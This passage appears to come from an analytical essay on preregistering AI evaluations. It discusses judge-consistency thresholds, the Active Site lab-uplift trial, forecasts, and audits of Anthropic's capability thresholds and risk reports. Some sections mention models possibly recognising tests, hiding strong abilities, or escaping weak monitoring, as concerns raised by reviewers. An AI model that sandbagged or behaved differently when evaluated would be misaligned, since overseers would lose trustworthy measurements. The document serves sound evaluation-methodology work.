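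Carro and colleagues offer a partial safeguard against registering a study that is already finished. If reviewers can request changes to the plan, someone who has already collected the data cannot easily make them. This works only when the reviewer can insist on the changes, as a regulator or an auditor might.

They applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case. This shows that it suits many kinds of evaluation, but not that teams who use it get more reliable results. They advise against using it for work with very short deadlines, pure exploration, and routine tests whose methods are already settled. They suggest that protocols from psychology and the social sciences may work better for studies of human uplift.

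### Thresholds that nobody had measured

An evaluator who fixes every number before running a pilot may commit to a test that nothing could pass. This happened to Zhu and Zhang (2026) in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They wanted to know whether a language model could predict, from part of a worked arithmetic solution, whether the final answer would be right. They first required the model's readings to meet consistency thresholds fixed in advance. The model failed two versions of this check, so they never reached their main question.

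In the first version, the judge twice estimated the chance that each of four solutions was correct. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. In the second version, a judge ranked ten solutions in each of 100 requests. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent exactly the same requests to the same model, with randomness set to zero. It returned the same ranking for 78 of the requests, below the required 99. Every request had succeeded, and none of the information the provider returned about the model had changed.

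Two other measures would have made this result look better. The judge kept the same first choice 95% of the time, and it kept any two solutions in the same order 98.6% of the time. If the plan had not fixed the measure in advance, the researchers could have chosen one of these afterwards and called the judge almost perfectly stable.

But the thresholds were poorly chosen, as Zhu and Zhang point out. In about 84% of the first set of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank and tiny fluctuations reshuffled the order. The 99% requirement was out of reach because the judge had never been that consistent, not because it had changed overnight. In later preregistered tests, identical requests agreed about 80% of the time, whether they were sent on the same day or on different days. Across four providers, the typical figure ranged from 74% to 88%. On the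 researchers' own server, it was 99% when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy.

A pilot using about 2% of the calls would have revealed both problems. Zhu and Zhang now recommend measuring the judge's inconsistency, then simulating how often a good judge and a bad one would pass, and only then fixing the threshold. A good judge should pass at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%.

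An evaluator can combine this advice with early registration by filing twice. The first filing contains the question, the design and the rule for setting a threshold from the pilot's results. The evaluator then runs the pilot on sessions that will not appear in the main test, and fixes the threshold in a second filing before the main run begins.

Ranking ten similar solutions is harder than deciding whether a customer approved a deletion, so the 78% is not an estimate of how often a safety verdict would flip. The coding-agent company still has reason to check how often its judge's verdicts change. Its failure rates are around 0.2%, so a judge that changed its verdict on one session in 500 would change about as many verdicts as there are failures. The company could register a rule that combines several verdicts on each case. In a simulation based on their measurements, Zhu and Zhang found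 that combining five rankings raised exact agreement to 98%, and combining nine raised it to 99.9%. The company has to fix the number of verdicts in advance, because calling for a vote only when a verdict looks wrong would let it steer the result. Voting makes a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

### Plans that cannot be public

An evaluator may have good reasons not to publish a plan in full. The prompts in a biological weapons test may contain dangerous information. A developer could also train the model on published test items, either on purpose or because the web page ends up in the training data. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to register privately with a trusted third party or a review board, and to leave sensitive details out of the filing.

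An evaluator can commit publicly to a plan without revealing its text by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the fingerprint has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can recover the file from the fingerprint, or find a different file that matches it, with any practical amount of computing. A company can publish the fingerprint today and show the file to an auditor next year. If the auditor recalculates the fingerprint and it matches, the file has not changed. Zhu and Zhang published the fingerprint of every raw data file they withheld.

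A sealed plan needs some precautions:

- The company should seal as little as possible. It can usually publish the estimand, the number of items, the margin and the decision rule, and hash only the prompts.
- The sealed file should include a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider could guess at a short file and check each guess against the fingerprint.
- The public part should say who will open the file and when. Without that, the company could seal ten different plans and open the one that matches its results.

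The fingerprint proves that the file existed by a certain date, but it is not evidence that the plan is good or that nobody ran the test before taking the fingerprint.

To prevent training to the test, the company has to keep the items away from the people who train the model. It can publish the rule for choosing items and leave the items with a separate team or an outside evaluator. A stronger method is to register the sampling rule now and apply it to sessions that customers run in the weeks after the engineers freeze the candidate. Nobody could have trained on those sessions or tried them before the freeze, so the company is in nearly the same position as a drug company whose patients have not yet enrolled. Hostile sessions are too rare to collect this way, but testers can write new ones after the freeze. Once the training team has seen the failures in detail, those sessions are no longer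 a fair test of the next version.

### Recording deviations

Plans change for good reasons, such as a bug in a script or a judge that its provider withdraws. Vaccaro accepts deviations as long as the evaluator discloses and explains them, as do Carro and colleagues. How much the evaluator had seen when making the change matters most.

After GPT-5.4 Thinking came out, but before they looked at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues made their simulation more realistic and filed an amended plan. They therefore made the new forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release. After seeing the results, they found an error in the failure rates they had registered for the "challenging prompts". They corrected it and labelled the corrected inputs "not outcome-blind".

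Zhu and Zhang list eleven occasions when they excluded data, with the reason for each. In one, their software left less than eleven minutes between rounds of testing instead of the intended two hours. They stopped after 618 calls, excluded the data from the analysis but kept it on file, repaired the software and registered again. They also disclose that they settled part of their second plan after seeing two early results, so they do not describe that campaign as fully preregistered.

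The coding-agent company can follow the same practice:

1. Leave the original plan as it is and file each change as a separate, dated amendment.
2. Write down what changed, why, and which results anyone on the team had seen by then.
3. Run the original analysis as well, if it is still possible, and report both results.
4. Label a result as exploratory if the change behind it came after the team had seen the outcomes.
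5. Keep excluded runs on file, with their number and the reason for leaving them out.
6. File the final report next to the plan with a full list of deviations, even if the list is empty.

Two invented entries show why the timing matters:

| Change | What the company had seen | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws the judge. The company switches to the next version and measures its error rates again | No results for either version of the agent | One result, still confirmatory |
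| The program that lists damage had wrongly counted files the agent created itself. The company corrects it | The full result, with the upper end of the interval at +0.12 points | +0.12 under the original program and +0.08 under the corrected one |

The second change turns a failure into a pass, because +0.08 is within the margin of +0.10. The correction is valid, since the company had defined damage as the loss of something that existed before the session, and +0.08 is probably the better figure. But the engineers looked for mistakes because they disliked the result. If a mistake had favoured the new version, they might never have found it. The company should keep the old version as the default for now, and run the corrected program on fresh sessions under a new plan.

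## A laboratory trial followed from plan to result

The coding-agent company's plan and deviations are invented, but a real biology trial in the summer of 2025 went through most of the same steps. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, wanted to know whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Models were already beating experts on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether that ability would help a beginner in a laboratory.

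*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial, with 39 sessions of four hours each, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All of them attempted five tasks that used low-risk materials and resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. Participants had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

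### The estimand and the plan

Hong and colleagues based their analysis plan on ICH's framework, so the five attributes are easy to fill in.

| Attribute | In the Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, against the internet alone |
| Population | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in this kind of laboratory work |
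| Variable | Whether the participant completed all three core tasks within the eight weeks |
| Intercurrent events | Dropping out, withdrawing or breaking the rules. The participant's result counts regardless (treatment policy) |
| Population-level summary | Difference between the shares of each group that succeeded |

The treatment changed during the trial when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out and the AI group got access to both. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what the public versions would allow.

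Under the treatment policy strategy, people stayed in their assigned groups even if they did not follow the assignment. Two members of the AI group left within 48 hours without using the tools but still counted as part of it. Four people in the internet group who admitted using AI at least once also stayed in their group. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

The team registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began. It registered the statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had been in which group. Until then, the investigators, the statistician, the analysts and all but two of the staff did not know the group assignments. Those two were coordinators who collected the samples and took no part in designing the study, assessing outcomes or analysing data. Participants submitted their work under secret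 codes, and the assessors received samples from both groups mixed together. The participants knew their own group because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this may have affected how hard they tried.

Outsiders can check even the random assignment. The statistician drew random numbers from NIST's public stream at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could have repeated the draw until the groups looked favourable.

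After the last session but before unblinding, the team cut the amount of virus required for success on the primary outcome to a fifth of the original figure. It had given participants too little starting material for the original target to be reasonable, and it set the new one to match what its own staff could achieve. Because of the blinding, nobody could have picked a threshold to favour one group. However, the paper gives results only for the new threshold, so readers cannot tell how many of the successes depended on the change.

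### Nine successes among 153 people

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio, which is the first share divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The one-sided test, used only to check whether AI helps, gave P = 0.759.

The result is therefore consistent with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more members of the AI group had succeeded, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%.

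The team had planned for many more successes. Using pilot simulations, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. By a similar calculation, 90% power to detect a doubling of that rate would require about 350 people per group.

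The trial rules out some large effects when they are measured in percentage points, but it doesn't rule out a large relative effect. The estimated difference between the shares, which was the registered measure, was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. That interval excludes the 21.6-point gain in the team's plan. But a gain of 6.9 points would still double the success rate, and someone worried about how many beginners could build a virus would call that large. AI clearly did not make most beginners competent that summer, but it may have doubled the small number who succeeded.

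### Everyone randomised, or only those who attended

The secondary outcomes were the separate success rates for four of the five tasks, and the biggest difference was in the task of growing cells. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on which participants the analysis includes.

| Who counts | AI group | Internet group | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
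| Those who attended | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

The second row is a per-protocol analysis, which covers only people who followed the study's rules closely enough. In this trial, they had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or complete all five tasks early. The 25 people excluded came almost equally from the two groups, and only four of them had grown the cells, two in each group. Excluding them removed mostly failures, which raised both success rates and widened the gap between them.

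The analysis of everyone randomised estimates the effect of offering AI to a group of beginners, some of whom will give up. The per-protocol analysis is meant to estimate the effect on beginners who persist, which may be closer to the security concern, since a determined attacker would not skip sessions. But excluding participants, like dropping refused sessions from an evaluation, may leave groups that are no longer comparable, for example if AI's mistakes drove away the weaker participants. There is no clear sign of this, because similar numbers left each group and a blinded committee decided who qualified, but participants may still have left the two groups for different reasons.

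The plan named the analysis of everyone randomised as the main one, so 0.059 is the figure to quote. But Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", a stronger claim than their main analysis supports.

The choice of significance test also mattered. The original registration specified a z-test, which relies on an approximation that breaks down when successes are rare. The analysis plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which does not need the approximation. For the primary outcome, neither test comes close to significance. For growing cells among everyone randomised, the simplest version of the z-test gives a P-value of about 0.04, while Fisher's test gives 0.059. Choosing the test after unblinding would have let the team put this result on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, but it had already committed to Fisher's test.

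It also did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, on the grounds that each measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a P-value of 0.0125 or less, and even the attenders' result does not meet that threshold. The finding is a good reason to test cell growing again, but it does not establish that AI helps with growing cells.

### The estimate nobody had planned

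Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks. They used a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions and updates them with the data. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the five estimates towards a common average, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the others. It also accounts for differences in skill between participants.

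The model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and an 85.5% probability of being above 1. The upper limit is the same as the primary result's only by coincidence.

The team labels this analysis post hoc, meaning that they decided on it after seeing the results. That is not a reason to ignore it, because they compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, not the one with the largest effect. The other versions also gave similar pooled estimates. But the team decided to pool the tasks only after the planned analysis proved uninformative, and other teams might have pooled different tasks or made different assumptions.

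The estimate also concerns a new question, success at one typical task, and it draws partly on measuring liquids and RNA, which are outside the core sequence. For completing the whole sequence, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both figures would be useful for planning the next trial, but neither is the result of this one. The claim that AI's effect on a typical task was below 2.6-fold depends on the assumption that the five tasks resemble each other.

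Summaries can easily leave out which analyses were post hoc. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 as the best estimate of AI's effect, directly after the primary result, without saying that this analysis was post hoc. It then expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect. The registered analysis alone would not justify that confidence if "large" includes a doubling.

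An exploratory analysis of partial progress also favoured AI. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The 22 results depend on one another, because the same people went through the steps in order, and someone who never starts a task misses every step in it.

### What registration prevented, and what it could not

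The team had registered the completion rate for the core tasks as its primary outcome, so that result came first, whatever it was. Without registration, the team could have led with any of several positive findings. Among attenders, AI users grew cells more successfully. Among everyone randomised, they succeeded about six days earlier (P = 0.02), and they were ahead on nearly every step. To reassure people, the team could instead have cited the DNA assembly task, on which the AI group did slightly worse. The funders might also have preferred different headlines. They included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Both were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

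Registering the plan could not correct the team's guess about how hard the tasks were. The team had committed to a primary outcome that very few participants reached, and the trial was too small to learn much from so few. Partial progress would have been a more sensitive primary outcome but a less direct one, because completing half the steps does not produce a virus. A larger pilot might have shown how hard the tasks were before the team had to choose a primary outcome.

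Registration also doesn't guarantee that a recorded step means what its name suggests. In the original data, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for assembling DNA had requested the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. This suggested that beginners knew what to do but lacked the manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks. They found that many people had requested both right and wrong components, then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 29 people had made choices on their last attempt that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

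The reanalysis does not change the primary outcome, but it does change the likely explanation. The models had often given wrong advice on a part of the task that needs no manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit, even if beginners' manual skill is no better. This reanalysis was also done after the results were out, so its conclusion should be treated as a prediction to test in the next trial.

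### Forecasts recorded before the results

A finding of no significant difference can look obvious afterwards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what they expected before the results came in. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

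| Expected share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's own planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Observed** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but almost everyone overestimated how well the beginners would do.

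The trial contradicts these forecasts more clearly for the AI group than for the internet group. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The internet group's interval runs from about 3% to 14%, so the overall forecast of 12% could still be right. The median forecasts also imply that AI would roughly double the success rate, and the trial's interval for that ratio includes a doubling.

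Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Anyone who later runs such a trial can compare the forecasters' reactions with the ones they predicted. In METR's post, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls recorded predictions a very useful reference point for interpreting the result.

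### A large advantage at the computer

Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found that AI gave beginners a large advantage. The beginners answered difficult biology questions and solved design and coding problems on a computer. Some had AI and others had only the internet. The study used eight sets of tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The beginners with AI did better on seven of the sets. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

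The abstract describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. It is larger than the ratio of success rates, which is about 3.4, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. A ratio of 3.4 is still a large effect, and it is above the upper limit of 2.62 for the laboratory trial's primary outcome.

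The gap is likely due to what each study measured. Newer models cannot explain it, because both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025. On a computer task, a beginner can often hand in the model's answer. About 80% of the AI users in that study reported getting direct answers to key questions, and the models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them. In the laboratory, participants still had to turn a correct answer into living cells or a working piece of DNA, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

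The computer study also had a different design. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one task each. Ten people can give enough answers to make the average on those questions precise, but they provide limited evidence about beginners in general. The main text does not mention a registered plan, and some participants found test questions posted online. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

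Scores on computer tasks are a doubtful surrogate for laboratory ability if AI can more than triple them while hardly changing what people achieve in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to a physical laboratory. The trial may also understate how much AI can help someone who uses it well. Despite four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their cells. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

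### Whether beginners are the right people to test

Some critics accept the trial's result but think it studied the wrong population. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. If so, a safety policy that takes effect only once beginners succeed will come too late. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior US biodefence researcher. The most worrying user may be someone with partial training who is stuck on one problem that AI could solve.

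The main reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if able to. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Beginners then matter more unless an expert is over 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The gap could be that large for a complete attack, because a beginner would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, and the trial tested neither. Experts may also gain less from a model, because they already know much of what it could tell them. The evidence so far does not settle whether they do. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction.

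Beginners are also more practical to study. They are easy to recruit and roughly alike, so random assignment produces comparable groups. Experts range from new postdoctoral researchers to professors with twenty years of experience, so a small trial could end up with unequal groups. METR adds that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that studying dangerous research with experts needs closer oversight. It still considers trials with experts essential and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

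One proposed design has each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of them using AI first. Comparing each expert's two results makes differences in experience matter much less, but the tasks must be equally difficult, and something learned in the first may help with the second. With about a hundred experts, ordinary random assignment might be enough. Either design would need a new estimand. The population might be researchers two to five years past their doctorate, and the variable might be the time they take to finish, since most would eventually succeed without AI.

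## Checking a published safety claim against what was planned

Anyone can compare the Active Site paper with its registered plan, as they can for most medical trials, but few readers do. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford made this comparison for all 67 randomised trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They looked for a protocol written before each trial began or, if they couldn't find one, the registry entry from that time. They then listed the outcomes the investigators had promised to report and searched the published article for each one.

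*COMPare* (2019) found that only 9 of the 67 articles it checked needed no correction. On average, investigators correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about the other 58 articles. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

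Some editors objected that registry entries are often incomplete and that plans change for good reasons. The project had allowed for changes by accepting any that the article declared. The objection about incomplete entries is fair, because a discrepancy can come from careless registration as well as from picking the best result. The counts show how often readers were not told of a change, but they don't show how often investigators cheated.

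### Four steps for a reader

The same check works on an AI safety claim, with some adjustments.

1. **Recover the estimand from the report.** Write down which system the developer tested and with what safeguards, which inputs it used, what counted as a failure, what happened to refusals and crashes, and how the results became one figure. For attacks, add the number of attempts and the judge. Leave a blank for anything the developer does not state.
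2. **Find the earliest dated statement of the plan or threshold.** It may be in a registry, in the developer's safety framework or in an archived copy of a web page. If there is none, use the developer's report on its previous model. That report at least shows which tests the developer considered right before it had results for the new one.
3. **Compare outcomes, exclusions and inputs.** Look for promised results that are missing as well as for new ones.
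4. **Label each difference.**

| Label | What the reader found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The report matches the plan | Active Site put completion of the three core tasks first |
| Changed before the results | A declared change, made before anyone could see which result it favoured | Active Site cut the amount of virus required for success before unblinding |
| Changed after the results | A declared change, made when the team had seen outcomes | OpenAI's forecasters corrected their inputs and labelled them "not outcome-blind" |
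| Undeclared | The plan and the report differ, and nobody mentions it | Most of the trials that COMPare checked |
| No plan found | There is nothing dated to compare with | A developer reports 4% compliance on a test it has never mentioned before |

Any finding that depends on a change made after the results came in counts as exploratory. Readers of AI reports will probably use the label "No plan found" most often.

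### Anthropic's tests for automated research

Anthropic is a good subject for the procedure because it publishes dated thresholds. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

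One of these capabilities is automated AI research, which could advance AI faster than anyone can make it safe. In the March 2025 version of the framework, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic could not easily test this directly, so it relied on surrogates. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it used a set of hard software problems and two in-house suites of research tasks, such as speeding up low-level programs, training a language model and writing a compiler. It also surveyed staff who used the model.

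By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most of these tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too high for the results to rule anything out. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a task with a threshold of a 100-fold speed-up, on which the model achieved 427-fold with one experimental scaffold. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

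Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR describes in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. By Anthropic's count, none of them thought that better supporting software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

| What to compare | Earlier statement | What Anthropic did later | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
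| The threshold for Opus 4.6 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work (March 2025) | Judged Opus 4.6 against the same threshold | Kept |
| The evidence that decides | Automated tests alongside a staff survey (November 2025) | Relied mainly on the survey (February 2026) | Changed after the results |
| The survey count | Answers from 16 employees | Counted one missing answer to a question as a "no" | Undeclared until METR's review |
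| The threshold for later models | The framework as it stood in February 2026 | Listed an updated threshold in August 2026 | Declared, but the reader has to check what Anthropic had seen by then |

Anthropic's reliance on a survey can be defended as a justified update, because the tests could rule out a model's ability to do a researcher's job but could not establish it. A model that cannot train a small language model cannot do the job, but one that can may still be unable to choose problems or work for weeks without a clear goal. Once the scores were high, Anthropic needed other evidence. It had already used a survey for Opus 4.5, and it disclosed that the tests were saturated. METR later agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, citing its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

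Those who think the standard changed reply that reaching a threshold has to have consequences. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the release was correct but that the system for deciding had broken down. If a model does extremely well on every test for a property, Mowshowitz argues, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. When the results became worrying, Anthropic replaced them with the opinions of a few of its employees.

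The survey was also weak evidence. METR criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if the 16 employees were a random sample and all had answered "no", up to 17% of staff could have held the opposite view, by the same formula that gives the upper bound for a test with no failures. A larger survey would narrow that range, but would still measure what employees believe about the model instead of what it can do. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a danger that its threshold did not capture, that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates the whole job.

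METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic was probably correct about Opus 4.6, but it accepted weaker evidence than before, and it decided to do so after it knew the scores. It could have avoided much of the dispute by deciding in advance what to do if a test was saturated, such as having an outside evaluator run longer tasks before release.

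METR set a good example for reviewers in how it handled the corrections. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so it published both its review of the original and an updated review that anticipated the changes, which lets readers see what the first version got wrong.

### A threshold of words and a factor of two

The framework changed at about the same time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the old structure with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. In a separate post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Further revisions followed, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. All these versions contain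 a dated changelog, which saves the reader much of the work in step 2.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

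The public and private versions of the report also differed, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, using METR's findings. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to 2.

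A gap that small can depend on the method of calculation. METR separately estimated how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks since October 2025, which is a different quantity because it includes the effect of more staff and everything else that changed. METR's main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A developer that ties a precaution to a number of this kind should specify the estimator when it sets the threshold. Otherwise it can later choose an estimator that puts the result above or below the threshold, as it prefers.

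Readers cannot repeat most of the work behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR described the important redactions where it could, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

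### An outside check on "the risk is low"

The August report also contains a much broader claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A reader can recover part of the estimand, because the claim covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including unreleased ones, and harm from use inside or outside the company. But the only population-level summary is the word "low", and a reader can't tell from it what Anthropic would have had to observe to choose a different word.

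Anthropic supports the claim with eight narrower ones. For instance, it argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version,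 they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both documents call the risk "low", but the reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the argument but not check the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

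Comparing the August and February claims also raises a question about inputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic downgraded its February safety verdict and disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without bioweapon filters. An estimate of the risk from filtered use would not cover those exchanges, so a reader should check whether a developer's description of its safeguards applies to everyone who uses the model.

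In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that checking claims is the right priority. She thinks AI companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Her objection is fair for claims as broad as "the risk is low", because the four steps can show that such a claim has no fixed meaning but can't give it one.

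### What academic papers leave out

Academic papers often make the first step just as hard, even though the researchers are not selling the models they test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They searched a database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574. They used an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI to compare each paper's models with the best one available to the public when the researchers ran their tests.

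| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Median distance behind the best available model | 10.45 points on the index |
| Growth of that distance | 4.07 points a year |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of particular models | 52.5% (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) |
| Full papers that give the date of testing | 18.4% |
| Full papers on reasoning models that disclose whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |

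Ten points is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may be reading about a small, old model with reasoning turned off. In clinical trial terms, the authors tested one drug and described the result as if it applied to the whole class.

The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Most papers do not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. In the 746 papers that did give one and tested a model listed on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. This could mean that the estimated dates are too late, or that researchers who report dates also use newer models. The audit also cannot show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests with better models.

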